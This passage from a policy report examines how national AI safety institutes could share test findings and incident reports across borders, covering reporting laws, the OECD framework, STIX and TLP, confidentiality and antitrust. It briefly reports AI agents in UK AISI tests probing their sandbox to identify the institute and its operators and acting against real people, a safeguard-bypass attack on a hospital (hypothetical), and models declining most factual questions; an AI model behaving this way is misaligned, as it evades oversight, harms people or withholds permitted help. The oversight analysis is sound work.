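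However, keeping a dataset secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes like the faulty puzzles in the Network's third joint test. At least one other institute should therefore read the hazardous items under strict terms, preferably long before anyone needs the result.

Judging which details are safe to publish is also getting harder. In October 2026 UK AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited published information, and what that implied for controls on access to the tools. If an agent can rebuild a tool from a description of the method, withholding the tool achieves little. Evaluators may therefore have to describe parts of their methods in less detail than the Canadian argument supports.

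### What companies have permitted

Companies have sometimes given more access than their contracts with governments might suggest. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal alignment tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

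Direct competitors did this, so developers can hardly claim that opening a model to an outsider is impossible. The exercise is good evidence that B could, given several weeks, get access to a released model with some safeguards off. It did not test access to unreleased models, sharing of test items, or working to an emergency deadline.

Two AI developers gave outside evaluators deeper access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It likened them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently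 within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In its first findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had up to late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. METR could examine that evidence, but a foreign government reading the report has to trust METR's account of it.

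Embedded assessors could still save B a lot of time by telling it within hours whether customers are buying the version that A tested, or whether the developer's own test results match A's. Their agreements would have to permit such answers in advance and limit how long the company may take to review them.

The White House has taken a looser approach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to work with external auditors, but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* notes that they can apparently choose their own and needn't publish the findings. Such an audit may improve a company's controls, but B couldn't count on seeing the results.

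### Whether the evaluator is safe

Every institute that receives a model without safeguards, or a set of working attacks, is another place they can leak from. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator might use such a model for a cyberattack, but leaks through ordinary security weaknesses are probably more likely. In April 2026, UK AISI described an AI agent it had put in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

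UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in August, after agents in one of them had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) sets out the three changes it made before resuming most of its evaluations around 1 October:

- It tightened its control of agents' internet access.
- It began to monitor evaluations in real time, while they run.
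- It reassessed how it designs the tests and the environments around them.

The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which the institute describes as a first phase.

The first change involves a trade-off, since UK AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. An agent without it may do worse, so a low score might reflect the tighter controls rather than a weaker model. The evaluation log should record what the agents could access, because institutes need to know this when they compare results from before and after such a change.

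The pause also stopped the riskiest testing for about two months. An institute that had planned to ask UK AISI for an urgent rerun in September would have had to look elsewhere, and few other institutes had the models or the equipment.

Before A sends anything hazardous, it will want to know whether B has similar protections. B could answer in advance with a short description of who can open the files, where it stores them, whether its test machines can reach the internet, and who watches a test at night. A could then decide beforehand what B may receive. If B's security isn't good enough for the full logs, A can offer redacted ones and invite two of B's specialists to watch the rerun.

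## Incident reports that another country can use

Institute B can check Institute A's finding only because A shared it. If criminals had discovered the model's ability first, nobody would have had a test result to send. The developer might have noticed a suspicious account, or a hospital might have found its records locked, but B would have learned of it only if one of them told an authority that then told B. Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers to report some such events, but these laws don't cover what A found, and they don't require the authorities to inform foreign institutes.

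### What counts as an incident

Four terms describe different stages of the same danger:

- A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could use to cause harm, such as a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards.
- A hazard is a situation that could plausibly lead to harm. A's model is a hazard because it is on sale, can break into defended networks, and may have weak safeguards.
- A near miss is an event in which harm almost followed. For example, a customer uses the model to enter a hospital's network, but the night staff cut the connection before anything stops working.
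- An incident, in the narrow sense, is an event that did cause harm. In a broader sense, the word also includes near misses.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses the narrow sense. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. If the event could only "plausibly" lead to such harm, the OECD calls it a hazard, so the hospital's near miss and A's test result are both hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, accepts both harms and near harms.

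The EU AI Act sets a higher threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that all of these require actual harm, with a partial exception for rights.

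California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
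3. Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger can apply when no one has been harmed, and it excludes evaluations designed to bring out deception. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same list.

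SB 53 alone defines an incident in two ways. Its whistleblower provisions include thefts of model weights that cause only property damage, while its reporting rules require death or injury. Gomez and colleagues quote the whistleblower definition when they discuss what companies must report, and a foreign lawyer in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

These differences matter when B is told there is nothing to report. A model may have been involved in several near misses even if an EU official says the AI Office has received no serious-incident reports about it.

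### Who must report, and how fast

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | Due to apply from August 2026, according to the Commission in 2025 |
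| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are at risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

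Article 55 is the EU duty that matters most for advanced models, and the voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day limit also applies when the developer has reason to suspect its model but isn't sure. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

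California's and New York's reporting deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that spends three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies could argue it is still on time. New York's 72 hours begin as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. But B has only 48 hours in all, and even a report filed at the EU's two-day limit would arrive after that time had run out, before anyone in Brussels could call B.

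New York will require large developers to name three contacts for inquiries about the law from the state office or "other governmental entities". This would help with B's need for a telephone number, but the act doesn't say whether a foreign institute would count as one of those entities.

### The test result and the hospital

Suppose the developer is American and sells A's model in the EU, California and New York. In one version of the case, A finds the dangerous capability and nobody has been harmed. In the other, a customer bypasses the safeguards and tells the model to attack a hospital in an EU country. The hospital loses its records for three days, and two patients die. B is outside the EU and wants to know whether its own hospitals could be attacked too.

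| Regime | Capability found, no harm | Hospital attacked, two deaths | Does B learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Not reportable as a serious incident | Reportable to the AI Office within 2 days if the disruption counts as irreversible; otherwise probably within 5 | Only if the AI Office may share the report and chooses to |
| California | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not under this law, which lists only American recipients |
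| New York, from 2027 | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Possibly, if the office has a report and shares it |
| OECD framework | A hazard; reporting is voluntary | An incident; reporting is voluntary | Yes, if somebody submits a report and the OECD publishes it |

Two deaths may not qualify as a critical safety incident in either American state. They fall far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and three days without records would be unlikely to cost $1 billion. The event could still qualify as a loss of control, but neither law defines that term. A prosecutor could argue that the developer lost control when its safeguards failed, but the company could reply that the model did what its user asked. The 24-hour rule doesn't help, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

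In the EU, the argument would be about the word "irreversible". The hospital got its records back, so the developer could claim that the two-day limit didn't apply. The developer would still have to report the event because of the deaths and the break-in, but the report could come after B's 48 hours had passed.

If A has only a test result, no reporting duty applies, although the developer may have to update its risk report to the AI Office. California requires large developers to send quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk, but only for risks from internal use of their own models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a company need not tell the state about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The law also does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they report one. These laws apply to developers, so A itself has no duty under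 them.

Gomez and colleagues argue that some events should trigger a report before any harm occurs. They suggest this when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single body can see both the danger and its effects. A's model is already on sale, so time is short. The evidence is also divided, since A knows what the model can do, the developer can see what customers ask of it, and a hospital would be the first to notice damage. The likelihood of harm depends on the safeguards, which A suspects are weak but hasn't tested.

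The paper also tests eight escalation criteria on ten cases. Five cases were rated "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), two "alert" (countries should share information or offer help), and three "discard". One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers opened its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but a criminal could have done serious harm with the same data. A's finding deserves at least an alert for the same reason.

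The test is modest, since the researchers chose the cases and judged their own criteria, and they accept that other assessors might reach different answers. One discarded case also shows a danger for B. Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but the researchers discarded the case under their criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In an emergency, that confirmation might take longer than 48 hours.

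National institutes could cover A's case without waiting for new laws by agreeing to notify each other whenever a test shows that a model on sale can break into a defended network without human help. Governments must already report a single case of smallpox in much the same way. Because the trigger would be a factual test result, nobody would have to decide first whether it was an "incident".

### What the report should contain

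A report can reach B in time and still be of little use. As with a test result, B's staff need the exact version of the model, the state of its safeguards and the terms of handling. For an incident, they also need to know which product or service the model was part of and what happened, with events in order, times and a time zone, and facts separate from guesses. The sender should give the harm so far and the worst harm that could plausibly follow, as well as how many people and organisations the event affected, of what kind, and in which countries. Confidence in the event and confidence in its cause need separate entries, because the sender may be certain that a hospital lost its records but only 60% sure that an AI caused it. The sender should also describe what has been contained and what has not, since the same trick may still work from another account after the developer closes the attacker's.

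California's and New York's incident forms require only four entries: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. That may be enough to start an inquiry in Sacramento, but an institute in another country couldn't tell from it whether customers there were using the same version. Reports under the EU's Code cover much more, including a timeline, the chain of events, the affected parties, the model's role and an analysis of the cause. The European Commission published a template based on the Code in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

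The OECD framework is the leading attempt at a form that every country could use. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

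Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: title, description, how the AI is related to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The model's name and version are optional, as are the date, country, affected parties and any action taken. Someone could therefore file a complete report that an AI had shut down a hospital without specifying which AI, where or when. There is no field for confidence or handling restrictions.

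The short list of mandatory fields suits the OECD's aim of letting anyone report an incident, since a patient may not know which model the hospital uses. An institute or a developer usually knows or can find out. The framework lets other reporting systems make more fields mandatory, so the Network could require the version, date, country, affected parties and action taken, and add fields for confidence and handling.

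It would also have political support. The expert group behind the framework had co-chairs from the European Commission, NIST and the American institute. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the Commission aims to align AI Act monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible" (*Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, as republished by an Italian banking-law site).

### Grading the harm

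The OECD form offers five main levels of severity: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. This scale combines two questions, whether harm has occurred and how bad it is. A near miss that could have shut down every hospital in a country is a "serious hazard", which ranks below an "incident" in which one clinic lost a day's appointments. A form with separate scores for actual and possible harm would avoid this. Gomez and colleagues scored Moltbook in roughly this way, giving it 2–3 out of 5 for actual harm and 4–5 for possible harm.

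Widespread harm is also hard to grade. One of the paper's cases was the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The case scored 3 in several categories of harm but didn't reach 4 in any, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The paper still counts it as escalated, under a step that requires a 4, so the researchers must have relied on their own judgement at that point.

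Counts are easier to use abroad than severity grades. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, classifies incidents partly by whether they affect more than 100,000 clients, last over 24 hours, reach two or more member states, or cost more than €100,000. If a report records that an incident affected one hospital in one country, lasted three days and caused two deaths, another country can apply its own scale to those facts.

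### What cybersecurity already has

Security teams have exchanged urgent warnings across borders for many years, and two of their tools deal with problems that A and B share.

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), maintained by the standards body OASIS, is a format for threat reports that software can read. A STIX report consists of linked records. One might describe a piece of malicious software, another the group behind an attack, and a third the link between them. Each record has a permanent identifier and the time of its last change, and can carry a confidence score from 0 to 100. If a record contains the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, a hospital's security software can start blocking that file within minutes, without anyone retyping the fingerprint.

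The identifiers would be useful for AI incidents immediately. The developer, the hospital and A might each report the same attack, and without a shared identifier B could think there had been three attacks. A shared identifier would also let B replace Saturday's version of the report with Sunday's corrected version. STIX can also describe the steps of the attack using terms from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

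Other parts of STIX fit less well. A's finding doesn't contain a file to block, and a model that can write new attack code may leave a different fingerprint each time. STIX can record the version of a piece of software, but a company can change a model on its servers without renaming it. The STIX incident record is also very bare. Institutes would probably do best to put the technical traces of an attack in STIX, which cyber security agencies already use, and describe the model's role in an extended OECD form with the same identifier.

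The Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP, is simpler. It is a set of labels, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, that tell recipients how far they may pass a message:

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who received it directly |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | As above, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
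| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A could mark its redacted attack log RED for B's two specialists, its conclusion AMBER for the hospitals' security staff, and its advice to hospitals CLEAR so that ministers could publish it. Institutes could adopt TLP almost at once, since the labels work in an email or a telephone call. STIX records can also carry them, even on individual fields.

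The institutes would still have to agree on what AMBER means for them. For response teams with national responsibilities, "clients" includes the organisations they serve, but an AI institute may not formally serve any hospitals. If B finds this out on the second day, it will have to ask A for permission. TLP labels also have no legal force, so a label can't permit something that a contract or secrecy law forbids.

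### Blame and overload

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 experts and leaders ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among ways to improve AI security, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. The people who would write and read the reports have reason to worry about the cost.

A developer that reports promptly may be giving evidence to people who will later fine it. In California and New York, the attorney general brings the cases for penalties, and the New York office that receives the reports must consider sending them to the attorney general. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. An investigator could still use the report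 to decide what to ask for.

Fines alone won't get companies to report incidents frankly. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation and applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation costs less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A lawsuit after a frank report could cost far more.

A separate channel for near misses would probably work better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. In aviation, international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. UK AISI and the American institute aren't regulators, so a company could report a near miss to them with less fear of a fine. The EU's AI Office would find it harder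 to offer that reassurance because it is part of the Commission, which enforces the law.

The other worry is that a low threshold would bury the few important reports. Suppose B receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 are urgent. A junior member of staff sorts them using a checklist, catching nine of the urgent ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. B's specialists would then read about 59 reports a year, or roughly one a week. Most would be false alarms, but the workload is manageable. The more serious problem is the urgent report that was missed, and a second report of the same event from another country would give B another chance to catch it.

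Ongoing harm is harder to handle this way. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Requiring a report for every case would trigger constant alerts, but requiring none might leave other countries unaware of a sudden rise. The researchers propose reporting only abnormal changes in the rate, as banks already do with fraud losses. That requires a reliable normal rate, and companies don't yet count the same things. OpenAI's figure overlaps with Anthropic's measure of how often its chatbot could seriously disempower users, but an institute couldn't add the two together.

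## What the law lets an institute pass abroad

Suppose Institutes A and B have agreed on a form, and A has filled it in. Before A can send it, its lawyers have to check what A promised the developer, whether the form contains trade secrets or classified material, and whether export or privacy rules apply. No general law in the UK, the US, the EU or Canada forbids one institute to warn another, but different people, including some outside A, can delay different parts of the warning.

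### What A promised the developer

The first obstacle is likely to be A's own testing agreement. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements "support information-sharing", and evaluators from across the US government may take part in the tests. The announcement doesn't mention foreign institutes, so a CAISI lawyer couldn't assume that "information-sharing" includes sharing with Canada.

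Institute A's freedom to share results depends largely on how such an agreement defines confidential information. If the term covers only what the developer handed over, A can share its own count of six successes in ten. If it also covers anything A learned by using the model, A needs the developer's consent for every line of the form. A court might award little for a breach, but the developer could refuse to let A test its next model.

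Developers can act quickly when they want to. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with other techniques into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A company that can repair a product that quickly can also answer a request for consent quickly, but it has more reason to stall if consenting could lead a foreign government to warn people about the product.

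### Trade secrets and public records

Most officials have a legal duty to protect companies' secrets, even without a contract. A also has to consider whether a journalist could use a public-records request to B to obtain the warning A sent.

| | What limits A | What protects the warning once B has it |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The law of confidence | Freedom of Information Act 2000: section 27 (confidences from other states) and section 41 (information given in confidence) |
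| US | Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) | Freedom of Information Act: exemption 1 (classified information) and exemption 4 (trade secrets and confidential business information) |
| EU | AI Act, Article 78 | Regulation 1049/2001, Article 4 (international relations and commercial interests) |
| Canada | The law of confidence | Access to Information Act: section 13 (confidences from foreign governments) and section 20 (companies' secrets) |

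The American limit is the harshest because it is a criminal law. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or processes without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The law covers what officials learn through "any examination or investigation", which could include a model test. The developer's consent largely removes the problem.

Under section 13 of Canada's Access to Information Act, a department must withhold information that a foreign government gave it in confidence, unless that government agrees to its release or has already published it. An unclassified foreign warning is probably less protected from disclosure in the United States, where officials would have to fit it under an exemption written mainly for business information.

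### Article 78 of the AI Act

Of the four, only the EU has a confidentiality rule written for AI. Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the AI Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security interests and classified information.

Paragraph 5 matters most to a foreign institute. It lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if a confidentiality arrangement is already in place (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). If the AI Office were A and had no such arrangement with B's government, it would have to negotiate one within the 48 hours.

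The word "regulatory" is a further problem, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. A very similar paragraph in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act refers to "relevant authorities" (text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman), so a cautious lawyer might conclude that legislators meant the AI Act's wording to be narrower. The AI Office could avoid this argument by naming a British or American regulator as the formal recipient and allowing it to pass the material to the institute.

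Paragraph 4 is another possible basis for sharing, because it preserves the authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, including in "cross-border cooperation". That may help with a short safety warning, but the paragraph creates no new rights, so it is a weak basis for sending a company's logs to another continent.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators, although paragraph 5 partly does so for foreign regulators. The criticism is still useful to A and B because the usual arguments for secrecy concern competitors and the public, and B is neither.

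### Classified findings

If A's government classifies the finding, A usually can't release it without permission from whoever classified it. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some damaging disclosures by officials a crime, but exempts those made as part of their official duty. British officials therefore need approval from the right person, who may be hard to reach outside working hours.

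CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments, so some American results may be classified from the start. Britain and Canada already have a route for such material. They renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026), and the two governments will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have shared intelligence for decades.

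Only four of the Network's ten members belong to that group. If B were Japan or Kenya, A's government would have to rely on a separate security agreement or remove the classified parts.

### Export controls

Export rules can cover information as well as goods, and in June 2026 the US government applied them to AI models. On 12 June the commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers, not just the foreign ones. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude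 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Suppose A had been the American institute and made its finding during those 18 days. The letter restricted the models and access to them, so A could probably still have sent B a score. Inviting B's specialists to watch a rerun would have been riskier, because American rules treat releasing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The developer, whose servers would run the model, might have needed a licence first.

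A and B can't plan for when such a letter will come. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed this letter and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

A's logs may also fall under export controls, whichever country A is in. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries, covers some technical information for developing software that breaks into computers. It exempts information that people exchange to fix a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, provided the recipient is responsible for the repair or for coordinating it. B's national cyber security agency would fit that description better than B itself, so A should send the attack details to the agency and the evidence about the model to B.

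### Personal data and mandates

Data protection law is probably the easiest barrier to clear. The employees in A's simulated network are invented, so the logs should contain few real names unless the model reached the live internet. EU authorities can send data about real people to a foreign authority under an administrative arrangement, if the arrangement gives those people enforceable rights. A regulation on financial supervision, reproduced by Springlex (2025), recommends this route, and a parallel law for EU institutions gives the AI Office a similar one. If time is short, A can delete the names, because B doesn't need to know whose account the model used.

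The limits of an institute's mandate are mostly political. UK AISI is a directorate of a government department, according to the AI Security Institute, and CAISI exists because the commerce secretary created it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a plan to put CAISI into law, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) opens with a section on it. Until Congress passes such a law, CAISI has no statute requiring or forbidding it to warn Canada. A minister can authorise or stop sharing by such an institute within an hour.

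### Thurnherr's three groups

An institute may have good reasons not to share something even when the law allows it. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London proposes asking two questions about any item that would be useful to the Network. The first is whether it could include sensitive or proprietary information, and the second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the item. If either is yes, it holds the item back from the Network for now, though it may share it with a trusted ally. The institute decides less clear cases individually.

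| Thurnherr's group | Her examples | In A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluations and risk management, test software, incident definitions, lessons about running an institute | The software and the blank report form |
| Decide case by case | Detailed methods, results of tests once the model is released, early research, capability forecasts | The six successes in ten, and A's prompts |
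| Hold back from the Network | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, cyber incidents at AI companies | Nothing so far |

The Network's members already share much of the first group, such as Inspect and their guidance on evaluations. A's finding is in the second group because the model is on sale. But suppose the developer has also let A test a successor, due for release in a week, and the successor breaks in nine times out of ten. Or suppose thieves have copied the model's weights. B's government would urgently need to know either fact, but both belong in the third group. Emergencies tend to involve the newest models or recent incidents, and Thurnherr would largely withhold information about these.

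### Whether the reasons for withholding survive a crisis

Thurnherr's two main reasons are that companies may stop trusting an institute that shares their information and that material is more likely to leak when more people have it.

The first reason remains strong in a crisis, because A will still need the developer's goodwill for its next test. But it applies to warnings the developer didn't expect. If the developer agreed beforehand to a limited warning, A wouldn't betray anyone by sending it. The developer may also benefit, because a foreign government that hears only rumours about the successor could block it altogether.

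The risk of a leak rises with the number of institutes that receive the warning. If each institute had an independent 2% chance of leaking (an invented figure), telling B alone would carry a 2% risk, while telling all nine other members would carry about a 17% risk (1 − 0.98^9). Thurnherr's exception for trusted allies therefore solves most of the problem, but it leaves out members that have no close ally with a leading institute.

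How a crisis changes the danger of a leak depends on which details leak. A criminal could do little with the conclusion that the successor can break into defended networks. The exact attack steps would be most dangerous in the first few days, before anyone has fixed the flaws, so keeping them secret matters more than usual. If thieves have the weights, B needs to know which model they took and when. It doesn't need to know how they got in, and that information could help someone rob another developer.

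In an emergency, Thurnherr's reasons concerning access to the unreleased model still apply almost entirely, since B has no time to build a test for it anyway. Pre-release results and the fact that a theft occurred should move to the middle group, with the technical details still withheld. Thurnherr accepts that her categories need to be divided further and says that less detailed reports of company incidents could be shared.

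### When companies warn each other

If a customer finds a way around one developer's safeguards, it may also work on rival models. The developer can warn its rivals faster than any pair of governments could, but company lawyers are nervous about such contact because of competition law (antitrust law in the US). American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

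Describing the trick to rivals would probably be lawful. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks that sharing incident reports or testing each other's models is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. An agreement by several companies to withdraw their models would be much riskier, because courts could see it as collusion to restrict supply.

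Felstead compares four ways companies might pause work on a dangerous model. If each company decides alone, there is no agreement to challenge and little legal risk. A contract to pause together carries considerable legal risk. A shared auditor whose test result obliges every company to pause is somewhat easier to defend, but might still count as a joint restriction. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it don't break antitrust law.

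A could apply this distinction by telling three developers about the trick separately and letting each decide what to do, without collecting promises from one on behalf of another.

Companies already have one channel, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had been very cautious even in discussing how to spot distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that they hadn't discussed how to counter it, and that SpaceXAI and smaller developers aren't members. If A's developer isn't a member, its warning might not reach the six companies through the forum.

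### A legal safe harbour

A 2015 American cybersecurity law protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats. The law doesn't cover most AI risks, and ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that Congress has struggled to agree on its long-term renewal. Two senators introduced a similar bill for AI on 23 July 2026, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

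The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could exchange information or help about listed risks, including AI that helps with weapons or cyberattacks, disrupts critical infrastructure or escapes oversight. They wouldn't have to notify anyone first.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit a model, but only after sending the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The notice would be exempt from public-records requests.

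A company that relied on the bill in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the action had another purpose. The protection for exchanging information excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. Even if companies acted in good faith, the attorney general could seek to stop them in court by showing that their plan was likely to increase the overall risk.

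People who helped develop the bill argue for it in Just Security. They say that company lawyers won't let researchers call rivals without clear permission, and that the alternatives are slow. The Justice Department can issue a "business review letter" stating whether it would challenge a plan, but that often takes months. General guidance from the agencies could be quicker but wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

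Critics mostly object to the second kind of cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration dismissed a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown as an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance. One expert said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

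Companies are also cooperating without the bill. OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint work than the debate suggests.

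Congress could reasonably pass the first half of the bill without the second. A narrow right to exchange warnings would save hours of legal review and give companies little chance to restrict supply. But it wouldn't directly help B. The bill takes its definition of who may share from the 2015 law, which excludes foreign governments, and the bill wouldn't affect British or European competition law. It also wouldn't release A from its confidentiality agreement.

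### What A and B could sign beforehand

Governments could first make a standing agreement on sharing. It would name who may send and receive findings, set security standards for storing them, and specify whether B may share the findings with its cyber security agency and hospitals. It could also serve as the arrangement that Article 78 requires. In the 48-hour case, B could then brief its cyber agency without asking A's permission. The British-Canadian partnership could develop into such an agreement, but in its public text the partners promise to improve information-sharing and set out no terms for it.

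That agreement wouldn't bind the developer, so A would also need a consent clause in its testing agreement. A workable clause might have these terms:

1. It takes effect when a model breaks into a network with no planted way in, without human help. A decides whether this has happened.
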